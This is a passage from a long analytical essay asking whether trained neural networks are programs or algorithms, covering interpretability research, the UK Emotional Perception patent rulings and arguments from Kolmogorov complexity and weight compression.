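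In an earlier interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah asked listeners to imagine that someone had found a binary on the internet in 2012 that could do what neural networks now do. He thought everybody would have rushed to reverse engineer it. Presumably few of them would have doubted that it was a program.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Karpathy's account and Olah's differ over whether a network has source code. People compile ordinary source code into a binary, and they also read it to learn how the program works. Training data serves only the first purpose, since someone could read all 32,000 names in Karpathy's file without learning how the finished network chooses a letter. Karpathy's account therefore describes well how people make a network, while Olah's better describes the position of someone trying to read one.

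Some networks do have source code. People chose the whole-number weights of the original two-input network by hand, and a blog post, *weight oracles notes*, describes Tracr, a programming language whose programs compile into the weights of a transformer. It would be odd to deny that these networks are programs just because they consist of weights. But it doesn't follow that a trained network has the same kind of source code for someone to recover.

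A more serious difference is that many neurons in a network respond to several unrelated things. In ordinary software, most bytes of memory represent one thing, partly because that is easier for programmers and partly because it suits the hardware. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning them to overlapping combinations of neurons. This works as long as the features rarely occur together. In one experiment that Olah describes, a toy network fitted five features into two dimensions.

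The weights also overlap, and reading them one at a time can be misleading. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They multiplied its matrices together to calculate "virtual weights", each of which gives the direct effect of one part of the model on another, such as the effect of an input token on the score of a possible next token. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where "E" follows the token "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight leading directly from "IN" to the output favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

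The model has 4,096 tokens but represents each with only 256 numbers, so the connections share space. Training leaves some harmful connections in place because other parts of the network outweigh their effects. A compiler does not normally insert harmful instructions as a side effect of storing useful ones, although a binary can contain instructions that never run.

Turner and colleagues could delete the least effective 70% of the virtual weights while barely worsening the model's predictions. But writing out all the connections had turned 2.9 million weights into about 331 million, and tens of millions of helpful ones remained after the deletion. They suspect that a better choice of parts would give a shorter list of connections.

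Networks also have few branches. In ordinary code, a line such as "if the account is overdrawn" tells the reader which cases the program treats differently, and often why. A standard network performs the same multiplications for every input. Its only branches are tiny ones like the two `if` lines in the code above, and with n units of that kind there can be up to 2<sup>n</sup> patterns of which are zero and which are not. None of them has a label. (Some newer models do send each token through only part of the network, but training also decides which part.)

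### Two and a half centuries for one token

The code for *microgpt* gives a good idea of how much arithmetic a language model involves. For each token it uses every weight in its matrices in exactly one multiplication. Of the 4,192 weights, 3,504 take part in this way, and the other 688 belong to tables in which the model looks up tokens and positions. A person doing one multiplication per second would need just under an hour for each prediction. Producing the name "emma" takes five predictions, one for each letter and one to end the name, or nearly five hours. (This leaves out the comparisons between positions, which add a few hundred multiplications at most.)

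For a model with 8 billion weights, the same person, working without sleep, would need about 250 years for each token and 25,000 years for a 100-token paragraph.

Ordinary programs also carry out billions of steps, but people can understand them without following each one because the code is usually far shorter than the sequence of steps it produces. A three-line loop can repeat a billion times, and the reader needs to understand only those three lines. A forward pass uses each weight about once per token, so reading the weights is hardly less work than following the computation. Reading 8 billion weights at one per second would take about 250 years.

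Olah accepts that the largest models are enormous, but replies that compiled operating systems are also very large and people can often understand them eventually. In his 2023 talk he guessed that any interesting network is harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, would be for someone who knew nothing about it. He thinks the task is neither trivial nor impossible, and that researchers can start with small parts of a network and work outwards. The 250 years rule out understanding a model by doing its sums, but researchers could still find structure in the weights, which computers can search far faster than people can read.

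### Writing and understanding

In *Reading Made-Up Minds*, Steele (2026) argues that the debate has long confused being unable to write a network's weights with being unable to understand them. According to an old objection, the weights look meaningless, so training must be the only way to program a network. Steele traces versions of it from Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1988 epilogue to *Perceptrons* to Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase "giant inscrutable matrices". He agrees that nobody can write the weights of a large network by hand, and that nothing suggests anyone ever will, but he thinks it does not follow that nobody can understand them. A compiled program looks just as meaningless in raw form, and engineers who have lost the source use a decompiler to translate the machine instructions back into something like source code.

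Steele adds that researchers can already change a network without retraining it, though he thinks training is still the only practical way to build a large one. They can edit a stored fact or amplify a feature. Amplifying one feature made a version of the language model Claude insist that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Steele compares such changes to patching a binary without recompiling it.

Steele's own experiment tests whether networks contain anything like a variable that can hold different values. Given the sentence "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red", a capable model answers "blue" to a question about Anna's belief and "red" to a question about the world. Steele reports that the model stores the colour in a general slot, rather than a separate one for Anna, and that the slot doesn't record whose view the colour belongs to. Another part, at the position of the question,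 selects between Anna's belief and reality. By intervening on that part, he could switch the answers without changing the stored colour, and he found the same result in several model families.

A programmer might have written machinery like that, and Steele says that when interpretability researchers succeed, they find it disproportionately often. But their successes are a biased sample, because researchers who look for slots and variables will recognise the parts of a network that have them, while the other parts stay unread. Steele's findings are good evidence that some of the computation has this form, but much weaker evidence about the rest.

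Steele also admits that researchers mostly read the activations rather than the weights. In the comparison to a binary, this is like inspecting a program's memory while it runs. It can explain what happened on particular inputs, but a description that holds for every input has to come from the weights. Turner and colleagues found that the connections still overlap after researchers have separated the activations into more readable features. Steele's argument shows that a network is not necessarily incomprehensible just because nobody could have written it, but it does not show how much of a network anyone will be able to decompile.

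### Programming as something people do

Perhaps a program must be able to run and also be something that people write, read, check and repair. Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, approaches the question through operationalism, the physicist Percy Bridgman's view that a concept is just the set of operations people use to apply it. On that view, length measured with a ruler is a different concept from length measured by how long light takes to travel.

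Petricek compares how people execute, construct, understand and prove things about ordinary programs and trained networks, and finds that only execution is much the same. People can understand an ordinary program by studying the code or asking whoever wrote it, but nobody can say why a particular weight has its value without going back through the entire training process. People can also prove that an ordinary program meets its specification, though this may take a lot of work. With a network, they can check that the arithmetic is correct, but it is difficult to prove much about what the network does.

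He adds that the number of routes by which data can flow through a network grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 1,000 units in each layer, every extra layer multiplies the routes by 1,000. But many routes don't by themselves make a program unreadable. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no tests in a row has more than a billion routes through it, and people can read it without following each route because they can understand each test separately. A network is hard to read because people often cannot understand its units one at a time.

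Petricek asks in what sense networks are a different kind of program, rather than concluding that they are not programs. He suggests that large and small programs may differ in kind too, since people use different methods to understand them. The part of his argument that relies on human authors is weaker now. In the 2026 conversation, Karpathy said that from December 2025 the coding agents he used (AI systems that write and test software) produced large pieces of code that he no longer had to correct. No person wrote that code, but it is still code, and an engineer can open the file and read it. A program therefore does not need a human author. The other differences Petricek describes, in how people understand and check programs, are real, but they are reasons to call a network an unusual program.

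### Does a lookup table count too?

If every complete set of executable steps is a program, then the coin-flip table from earlier, together with its lookup rule, is a program. So is the first version of *microgpt*, which Karpathy built before adding a neural network. It is a table of 729 counts, showing how often each of the 27 tokens follows each of the 27. The counts come from the same names the network was trained on, and a computer can use them to invent names. Calling something a program in this sense may therefore give almost no information about it.

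The broad sense of "algorithm" is easy to satisfy, and it isn't meant to separate good methods from bad ones or readable programs from unreadable ones. But it is enough to answer the claim, which has come before the UK courts, that a network follows no procedure at all.

A network also differs from a table of all its answers. Olah observes that people can understand a program with a vast number of possible inputs because the code gives a "non-exponential description" of what it does, and that weights are a finite description too. The finished *microgpt* reads at most 16 tokens. The first marks the start of the name and the other 15 can be any letters, so there are 26<sup>15</sup>, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup>, full-length sequences. A complete table of the network's predictions would need a row for each of them, while the network has 4,192 weights.

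Those weights cannot store the 32,000 names either. At 16 bits per weight, they hold about 67,000 bits, or roughly two per name, and a random six-letter name needs about 28. To predict letters better than chance, the network has to use patterns that many names share, such as "u" following "q".

A network is therefore far more compact than a table of its answers, but there may be no description far more compact than the weights. A human reader would need such a description, because reading the weights themselves would take 250 years. The argument that weights are a program doesn't show whether one exists, because a computer would run the network identically in both cases.

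## The case that a trained network follows no instructions, and how UK courts ruled on it

Anyone who wants a UK patent on a neural network has a reason to deny that the network is a program. Section 1(2) of the Patents Act 1977 lists things that do not count as inventions, including mathematical methods, the presentation of information and any "program for a computer". The exclusion covers them only "as such", so a machine that uses a program can still qualify. For example, a computerised method of controlling an X-ray machine qualified, but a computerised system for financial trading did not. The section gives effect to Article 52 of the 1973 European Patent Convention.

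The startup Emotional Perception AI applied for a patent on a system that recommends music and other media. Existing sites mostly suggest tracks from the same human-assigned category, such as rock or folk. Emotional Perception wanted to suggest tracks that feel similar, whatever their genre. Its system trains on pairs of tracks with written descriptions, such as "happy" or "sad". One network turns the descriptions into vectors, and the distance between two vectors measures how differently people describe the tracks. A second network computes a vector for each track from properties a machine can measure, such as tone, speed and loudness. Training adjusts the second network's weights until the distances between its vectors match the distances between the description vectors. The second network can then compute a vector for a new track that has no description, and the system sends the user other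 tracks with nearby vectors.

A hearing officer at the UK Intellectual Property Office (UKIPO), Phil Thorpe, refused the application, and three courts then considered it in turn:

| Date | Decided by | Is the trained network a program? | Does the exclusion apply to the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Hearing officer | Yes | Yes |
| November 2023 | High Court | No | No |
| July 2024 | Court of Appeal | Yes | Yes |
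| February 2026 | Supreme Court | Yes | No |

### No author and no processor

Lord Justice Birss (2024), in *Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks v Emotional Perception AI Limited*, quotes Emotional Perception's argument that a program is a series of logical "if-then" statements, defined by a human programmer, which determine exactly what the computer does. The company said that a programmer must understand both the problem and its solution to write a program. It added that people use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to solve this way, and asked how a programmer could write a program when nobody understood the solution.

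The people who trained the music network chose its goal and its examples, perhaps with great insight, but they did not choose its weights or know in advance which patterns in the music it would depend on. The company added that even after training, it is normally impossible to understand how a network arrives at its answers. On this view, the weights are the state in which a process of adjustment happened to end, rather than a plan that anyone made.

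A second argument concerned hardware. Engineers can build a network as a physical circuit with, roughly, resistors and transistors for neurons and wires for the links between them. An ordinary computer has a central processing unit (CPU) that executes its instructions. According to NIPC Law's *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller in the Supreme Court* (2026), the company argued that a physical network has no CPU and no stored commands to execute. If the circuit has no program, the argument went, a simulation of it on an ordinary computer has none either, since it does the same thing in the same way. The computer does run software, but that software only imitates the circuit.

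According to the patent firm Mewburn Ellis's report on the Court of Appeal hearing, the company's lawyers also argued that a trained network is a composite whole that cannot be divided into a computer (the nodes and links) and a program (the weights).

The hardware argument is harder to answer than the one about authors. The grooves in a board determine where a marble rolls, but it would be strange to say that the marble follows instructions. Electrical signals passing through a fixed set of resistors seem much the same.

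### A computer with no program

In the High Court, Sir Anthony Mann allowed the company's appeal on 21 November 2023. He ruled partly on the basis that, as he believed, the Comptroller, who heads the patent office, had conceded that a hardware network was a computer but had no program. The Comptroller's lawyers later said that he had misunderstood them. Birss had doubts about that, but the company did not object, so the Court of Appeal could look at the question afresh.

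Mann held that a trained network built in hardware does not carry out a series of instructions that a human set beforehand, but operates according to something it has learned for itself. He took the same view of a network simulated in software, because in substance it works at a different level from the underlying software. He agreed that training involves a program, but considered this a subsidiary part of the claim.

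Mondaq's *English High Court decision AI inventions are patentable* quotes an earlier passage in which Mann asked whether a hardware network is a computer at all and described its frozen weights as something "which one might call instructions". So he accepted that the word could describe weights. His objection was that no person had laid the instructions down.

Eight days after the judgment, the UKIPO's *Examination of patent applications involving artificial neural networks (ANN)* (2023) announced an immediate change in how the office examined such applications.

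### Where instructions come from

The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 19 July 2024. Birss, with whom the other two judges agreed, defined a computer as a machine which processes information and a program as a set of instructions for a computer to do something. A program makes the machine process information in a particular way. Weights do this too, since the same machine performs a different task if engineers put different weights into it.

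Engineers can also train one machine and copy its weights into a second machine with the same layout, which can then perform the task without being trained. Birss mentions this only as background, but it is a good reply to the claim that a trained network is an indivisible whole, because copying the weights separates them from the machine.

Birss could think of no principle that would make the definition of a computer program require a human programmer. Computers already run machine code, which another program generates and which people find hard to follow. He saw no justification for a legal distinction between instructions created by a computer and those created by a person.

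The comparison with machine code does not settle the matter, because a compiler starts from source code and, as Olah pointed out, training has no equivalent. Emotional Perception could therefore argue that weights, unlike machine code, have no human author, even indirectly. Thorpe had tried to narrow this difference by denying that training is entirely independent of a programmer's instructions. That is true, but choosing the data and the goal is not the same as writing the weights.

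Birss also makes a stronger, more general point, that how a program came into being is irrelevant to whether it is one. Suppose that one person works out the rescaled two-input network by hand, and that gradient descent arrives at exactly the same numbers on another person's computer. The two files are identical, so any machine will do the same thing with both. If the first file is a program, it is hard to see how the second could not be one. Anyone who insists on a human author has to say that examining and running a file can never show whether it is a program, because the answer also depends on the file's history. History does matter for some concepts, since a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. But people care where a banknote came from because its value depends on who issued it, and nothing similar seems to be true of whether a machine can carry out a list of steps.

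The company's question about how anyone could program a solution they did not understand has a similar weakness. It is a good reason to think that no person could have written the network. But concluding that the network is not a program also requires assuming that only people produce programs, which is the point in dispute.

Birss dealt with the remaining differences more quickly:

- Weights are not a list of "if-then" statements, and to a significant extent they work in parallel instead of one after another. But they do cause a neuron to give a certain kind of output if it receives a certain kind of input.
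- Networks can solve problems that are difficult for conventional computers. Conventional computers also solve problems that are difficult for people.
- Some circuits have weights that nobody can alter. The chips in payment cards and washing machines also have programs that nobody can alter, and one can still distinguish the program from the chip.

He added that the company might have gained little by winning this argument. If weights were not a program, he found it hard to see why they would not be a mathematical method, which the same section also excludes. In a case about a sparsely connected network, a board of appeal at the European Patent Office had already said that a neural network relates to both programs and mathematical methods.

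After finding that the invention included a program, the court asked whether it made a technical contribution beyond that program. The judges thought it did not, because one song is a better recommendation than another based on a similarity that listeners perceive, which is subjective. The company lost its patent again, and within a week the UKIPO published new guidance, *Examining patent applications involving artificial neural networks* (2024).

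### Ovens, jukeboxes and frozen weights

The Supreme Court gave judgment on 11 February 2026 ([2026] UKSC 3). Lord Briggs and Lord Leggatt wrote it, and the other three judges agreed.

The company had objected to defining a computer as a machine that processes information. According to the patent firm Marks & Clerk, the company's counsel said this definition would cover a simple electronic filter circuit and an electromechanical toaster. Counsel for the Comptroller replied that a toaster's knob only sets a timer, which will always be a timer, whereas someone could reprogram the microprocessor in a modern dishwasher to control an oven.

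The judges agreed with the company that the definition was too broad. A basic oven, a smoke detector and an old-fashioned jukebox all process information, but people do not generally call them computers, because nobody uses them to perform computations. The judges also declined to limit computers to machines with a CPU, because engineers used analogue electronic computers before digital ones existed and are now developing quantum computers, which work in a fundamentally different way.

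The definition of a program had to be equally wide. The UK Intellectual Property Office's current guidance, *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the Patents Act 1977* (2026), gives the court's definition as a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to produce desired manipulations of data. The instructions determine the manipulations, but nobody needs to be able to foresee the results.

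The judges replied that the hardware argument confuses a network with the machine that runs it. *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the UK Supreme Court's official summary of the judgment, describes a network as an abstract model that takes in numbers, applies a series of mathematical operations and puts out numbers. Many kinds of hardware can carry out the same model, so the model is not itself a kind of hardware. On this view, the network is a program and the circuit that runs it is the computer. *Artificial Neural Networks are “programs for computers”* (Vade, 2026) summarises the ruling as saying that this holds even in the extreme case where a manufacturer has fixed the weights in a circuit and makes identical copies of it.

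In the Court of Appeal, Birss had identified the program with the weights and biases. The Supreme Court also counted as instructions the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer, the connections between neurons and the function each neuron applies. The Supreme Court's account is better, because a weight by itself is only part of an instruction.

The court's reasoning also suggests a difference between the resistors and the marble. A computer can simulate a marble rolling down a board, but the simulation doesn't move a real marble. When a computer simulates a circuit that adds two numbers, it produces the same sum as the circuit. A person with a pencil could produce that sum too. The music network's results are also numbers, so a laptop can produce the same results as a circuit.

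The company's filter circuit is still hard to classify. A simple filter outputs a weighted sum of its recent inputs, which is very close to what a single linear neuron computes. The judges held that a network is a program whether or not anyone can change it, so they could not exclude the filter for being impossible to reprogram. The remaining test is whether people use the device to perform computations, so a filter and a tiny frozen network might differ only in their use. The boundary is vague, but a network that computes long vectors so that a system can compare them clearly meets the test.

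### A program, but not an excluded one

Emotional Perception lost the argument about programs but won the appeal. Since 2006 UK courts had followed *Aerotel* and asked whether an invention's contribution lay solely in excluded matter. The Supreme Court replaced this test with the European Patent Office's "any hardware" approach, under which a claim is not excluded if it involves any physical hardware, however ordinary. The company's claims involved a database, a communications network and a user's device, and a neural network needs a machine to run on anyway. The claims therefore included a program but were not claims to a program "as such", and the patent office had been wrong to refuse them for that reason.

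The judges did not grant the patent. Passing the hardware test, which they called a very low hurdle, is not enough, because an invention must also be new and involve an inventive step. Before assessing the inventive step, examiners must now set aside any features that do not contribute to the invention's technical character. No UK court had applied this intermediate step before, and the judges had heard no detailed argument about it, so they sent the application back to the hearing officer.

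In its examination report of 28 May 2026, the patent office concluded that Emotional Perception's claims lacked an inventive step, according to GJE's *Emotional Perception the story continues*. World IP Review's *UKIPO's veto of Emotional Perception patent is 'not good for the economy'* (2026) reports that the office had refused the application again by 2 October. The hearing officer insisted that his reasoning was in line with the Supreme Court's, and the company's counsel complained of "archaic thinking".

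The patent office's guidance of 14 July 2026 treats the status of networks as settled. Under the guidance, examiners should object under section 1(2) only if a claim involves no technical means. The intermediate step is less settled. Lewis Silkin's *Charting a new course* (2026) discusses an early decision about on-screen dial gauges for boats, in which the hearing officer rejected much of the examiner's analysis and took a markedly different approach to that step.

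### What a ruling on patents can settle

The judges were deciding what a phrase in a treaty means, and some of their reasons have nothing to do with the nature of computation. They did not want to tie the treaty to whichever technology is common now, and they wanted UK law to agree with the European Patent Office's. The same phrase could mean something different in another statute.

The patent firm Carpmaels & Ransford argues in *Implications of the Emotional Perception AI ruling on UK patent law* that the Court of Appeal had to define computers and programs very broadly to reach results like the European ones, because under *Aerotel* a claim that did not engage the exclusion would not be tested for technical contribution. This is a plausible reason to discount the Court of Appeal's definitions, but a much weaker reason to discount the Supreme Court's, since the Supreme Court had abandoned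 *Aerotel* and narrowed the definition of a computer. Emotional Perception's claim would have passed the hardware test whether or not the network was a program, and the court still concluded that the network was a program.

The rulings' authority is limited to patent law, but their arguments against requiring a human author, a CPU or a list of "if-then" statements are good and do not depend on the Patents Act.

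None of the courts made readability part of the definition. In its written case to the Court of Appeal, the company said that people normally cannot understand how a trained network reaches its answers. Birss did not dispute this, but he did not think it mattered, any more than it does for machine code. The Supreme Court's definition requires instructions that a computer can follow, whether or not a person can.

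The judges also did not need to ask whether the network's method has a short description. Someone who thinks an algorithm must have one could accept everything the Supreme Court decided and still deny that the music network is an algorithm.

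## The case that an algorithm must be a short description

Seiller accepts that the music network is a program but refuses to call it an algorithm, although a network's chain of matrices would formally fit his definition of one. The chain restates the program step by step, so people learn nothing from it that they could not learn from the program.

Seiller thinks an algorithm should give people an intelligible description of a computation that they can pass on to others. He acknowledges that many people now also use the word for machine learning models and the decision systems of online platforms. He keeps his definition but adds a test for whether a program has a much shorter algorithm behind it. A network that passed would have "a strong intensional form of explainability", where "intensional" means that the explanation concerns how the network computes its outputs, not just what they are.

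The test uses a function f that grows more slowly than program length, so that f(n)/n shrinks towards zero as n grows. A program P has an "f-succinct" algorithm if it implements some algorithm A with

$$\mathrm{size}(A) \le f(\mathrm{size}(P))$$

If f is the square root, for example, a program of a million bits needs an algorithm of at most 1,000 bits.

Seiller leaves the choice of f open, and n/log<sub>2</sub>(n) also qualifies. With that choice, a program of a trillion bits, or about 60 billion 16-bit weights, could have a "succinct" algorithm of 25 billion bits, which is only 40 times shorter and far too long to read. Yet algorithms that were always exactly 1,000 times shorter than their programs would eventually fail the condition for every permitted f, because their share of the program's length never shrinks. The condition therefore concerns how descriptions grow as programs grow, and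 doesn't guarantee that anyone could read them.

### Kolmogorov complexity

To connect his test with existing mathematics, Seiller uses Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin introduced independently in the 1960s. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define the complexity K(x) of a string of bits x as, roughly, the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity, because one short line prints it:

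```
for i := 1 to 10000: print 1
```

The first million digits of π also have low complexity, although they look random, because a short program can calculate them. A record of 10,000 coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because the shortest program that prints it will be little shorter than the word "print" followed by all the flips.

The choice of programming language has little effect on K for long strings. A programmer can turn any Java program into a program in another language by putting a Java translator in front of it. The translator's length doesn't depend on the string, so switching languages changes K by at most a fixed amount.

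No program can calculate K for every string. A related result matters more here because it limits what anyone can prove about a particular network. For any reliable system of mathematical proof, there is some length L such that nobody can use the system to prove that a specific string has a complexity greater than L. Suppose someone could prove that a specific string has a complexity above a billion bits. A short program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that shows this for some string, and print that string. The program would need far fewer than a billion bits, so the string's complexity would also be below a billion bits, which contradicts the proof.

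*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that L, the limit on how high a particular string's Kolmogorov complexity can be proved to be, is often no more than a few thousand, while the largest AI models hold terabytes of information. Nobody will therefore be able to prove that a particular large network's weights have no short description, even though it can be proved that most strings have none.

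### Counting programs and descriptions

Seiller states as his main result that the proportion of programs of size n with an f-succinct algorithm tends to zero as n grows. He says this follows from standard counting arguments.

Here is the count for programs of a million bits, with the square root as f. There are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> such programs. (A network with 62,500 weights of 16 bits each is an example, and nearly every combination of bits is a possible set of weights.) The number of descriptions with at most 1,000 bits is

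$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{1000} = 2^{1001} - 1$$

If each description leads to at most one program, fewer than one program in 2<sup>998,999</sup> has a description that short. That fraction begins with about 300,000 zeros when written as a decimal. Fewer than one program in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits.

Seiller concludes that most large programs have no meaningful algorithmic description, and that people should not expect "generic parameter configurations" of a network to have one either.

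The calculation is right, but it assumes that each description specifies at most one program. Grünwald and Vitányi require this in their theory, though they allow an object to have many descriptions. Seiller deliberately defines algorithms so that many different programs can implement the same one, as they do with the remainder version of Euclid's method. If one short algorithm can cover a huge number of programs, the small number of short algorithms doesn't show that few programs have one.

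### An algorithm with a single arrow

In the extreme case, one algorithm covers every program that computes a given function:

```
start ---[ compute f ]---> end
```

Here f is whatever function the program computes. A program implements one of Seiller's diagrams by replacing the arrows with code, and this diagram has only one arrow, so the entire program can replace it.

Seiller's definitions allow "compute f" as an operation. He sets no limit on which operations an algorithm may use, and one of his examples admits every recursive function, roughly everything a computer can calculate. His diagram for mergesort even includes "sort" as an operation. He does not define "size", but if it means the number of stages and arrows, a diagram whose only arrow is "compute f" is equally small for every program. Every sufficiently large program would then have a succinct algorithm for any f that grows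 without limit, the opposite of what he set out to prove.

He does assume "a fixed implementation procedure transforming A into P" when he links succinct algorithms to Kolmogorov complexity. That condition would exclude this case, because no fixed procedure could turn the words "compute f" alone into a billion particular weights.

The simplest way to make this precise is to permit only a fixed list of basic operations, such as adding, comparing and copying, and to replace each operation with the same code every time. That excludes the one-arrow diagram, but also far too much else. If the longest piece of code has 50 instructions, a diagram with 1,000 arrows can produce a program of at most 50,000 instructions. Every algorithm would be at least a fiftieth of the length of its program, so no program beyond a certain size would pass the test. A program consisting of a million separate instructions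 to print 1 would fail, although "print 1 a million times" describes it completely.

A better restriction would let a description define new operations and reuse them freely, but count every definition towards its length. A description could use "sort" or "compute f" as an operation only if it included instructions for that operation. A fixed translator would turn each description into exactly one program, so the counting proof would work. But the test would then measure the Kolmogorov complexity of the program's text.

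That is a poor measure of whether a program has a short algorithm. Suppose a file contains Euclid's method followed by 999,000 random bits that the computer never reaches. The file almost certainly has no short description, because nothing much shorter can reproduce the random bits, but most people would say that its algorithm is Euclid's. The algorithm is also Euclid's under Seiller's original definition, since the useless bits can belong to the code that replaces one of the arrows. The rescaled two-input network is a smaller example, because "count the inputs that are on and cancel a pair" describes its method, but nobody could recover 0.37 and 2.9 from that description.

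Seiller's proof therefore fails under his own definition, in which one algorithm covers many programs. The proof succeeds under a stricter definition, but it shows only that most long programs cannot be reproduced from a short text, not that most of them use no short method.

Counting functions instead of programs, as with the coin-flip table, avoids the problem of useless bits. Almost no function of 20 on-off inputs has a program of 1,000 bits or fewer. But that argument concerns functions chosen at random, which engineers rarely train networks to compute.

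### What makes trained networks unusual

A statement that is true of almost all programs can be false of every program that anyone uses. For example, almost all sequences of a million letters are gibberish, but the text of a book is not. The counting argument applies to weights chosen at random. Training starts with random weights but then changes them, and it might change them enough to make a short description possible.

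Ordinary file compression suggests at first that a trained network does not have a short description. Many models store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent that sets the scale, and seven for the digits. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined language models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights and found that about four or five of the 16 bits were redundant. *ZipServ* (2026) reports a similar result, with about 10.6 bits needed per weight.

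But random numbers from a bell curve need about 10.5 bits in the same format, according to *LCT* (2026). Both the random numbers and the trained weights cluster around zero, so most of the 256 possible exponents hardly ever occur. The saving comes from the number format and has little to do with anything the network learned.

These measurements could not have detected a method in any case, because they depend only on how often each value occurs, not where. Shuffling all the weights within each matrix would break the network without changing the measurements.

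Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found much shorter descriptions by describing a training process instead of the finished weights. They use two networks, a teacher that learns from real data and a student. The student starts from a known state and generates numbered candidates for its own training data, using a random number generator that gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, the seed. A selection rule picks a candidate so that the chosen data follow the teacher's probabilities. The student trains on that candidate, and the process repeats. Anyone with the starting state, the seed and the numbers of the chosen candidates can repeat the student's training and get the same weights, without the teacher or the real data.

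The list is short when the two networks nearly agree, because the student's early candidates are then usually good enough. For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, Qiu and colleagues calculated a length of roughly one bit per weight. At that rate, the description of a student with a billion weights would take up about 125 megabytes, compared with 2 gigabytes for storing the weights at 16 bits each. Larger models needed fewer bits per weight, and among models that predicted equally well, the larger ones needed fewer bits in total.

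The description is of the student, which only approximates another network. Qiu and colleagues also calculated most of these lengths without producing the lists, since finding the right candidates can take impractically long. Still, the result is good evidence that training produces very unusual weights. If a network's weights were set by coin flips, describing it would take nearly as many bits as the weights themselves, so Seiller's proposition about typical programs is not a reason to think that trained networks lack a short description.

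If bits per weight keep falling towards zero as networks grow, these students will satisfy the repaired version of Seiller's test. But the description is a long list of candidate numbers, and nobody could learn from it how the student chooses a word. Seiller could fairly reply that the list is a recipe for making the student, not an algorithm that the student implements. If so, low Kolmogorov complexity does not show that a program has a succinct algorithm, even though a succinct algorithm with a fixed translator guarantees low complexity.

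### Learning rules and what they produce

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) starts by distinguishing the code that trains a network from the network it produces. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight and activation, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

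Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difference to compactness. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. No one knows a compact way to judge a Go position at a glance. People have tried to distil the game into books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that any small set of rules leaves out much that would improve a player's moves.

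They partly blame the enormous number of possible Go games, but that is weak evidence. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. The number of possible games grows without limit as the heaps get larger. Yet a player can win from every winnable position by following one short rule: write the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and move so that every column contains an even number of ones.

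A short program could play Go or chess perfectly by searching every possible continuation, but no computer could ever finish running it. So Lillicrap and Kording's claim about Go must be about descriptions that are both short and fast to run, as their phrase "instantaneous valuation" implies.

Lillicrap and Kording's argument about knowledge of the world is stronger. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. These facts don't follow from any general principle, and searching could not replace them. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that people recognise about 30,000 categories of objects and know many such facts about each. A network with comparable knowledge has to store it, so a complete description of the network must be long.

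Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking every atom, because the atoms are interchangeable. Lillicrap and Kording also reject this as a model for a shorter account of the brain, because brain cells may each be unique, with a history going back to the animal's birth. The same objection applies to the units of a trained network, which usually have different weights and different effects.

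They add that a useful intermediate language for networks would let programmers write a powerful image recogniser without training it. This requirement is too strict if the aim is understanding, because, as Steele argued about weights, people may be able to understand something they could not write.

### Two training recipes compared

The training code is short and produces the network, so perhaps the code is the short description people want. Whether it is short enough depends on what else someone needs to repeat the training.

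The Allen Institute for AI has released the training code, the data and intermediate versions of the weights for Olmo 3, its family of language models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The larger model has 32 billion weights, which take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The first stage of its training used 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 170 for every weight. For the code and data to be a shorter description than the weights, the data would have to compress to less than a tenth of a bit per token.

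Nobody can compress varied text that far. When Qiu and colleagues described networks through their actual training data, at just 20 tokens per weight, the descriptions were longer than the weights stored at 32 bits each. Other models are trained on even more data per weight. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists Qwen 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, as trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per weight. For these models, the training recipe, including the data, is much longer than the network.

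AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, is very different. It used no human games, so its training recipe consists of the rules, the learning code and a seed. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules and the learning method are simple to describe, while the trained weights hold megabytes of information. Suppose the code has 1,000 lines of 40 characters, or 40 kilobytes in all. A network of 10 megabytes would be 250 times longer. (The code also relies on standard software, but that is the same for every network and counts towards the fixed amount by which programming languages differ.)

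| | Olmo 3 (32 billion weights) | Game network trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 64 gigabytes | Megabytes |
| Needed to repeat the training | Code, seed, trillions of tokens | Code, seed, rules of the game |
| Is this shorter than the weights? | No | Yes |
| Does it show how the network chooses an output? | No | No |

Repeating the self-play would take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and the computers would have to do the arithmetic in the same order, or rounding errors could change the result. But Kolmogorov's definition sets no limit on time, so the game network is simple by that standard.

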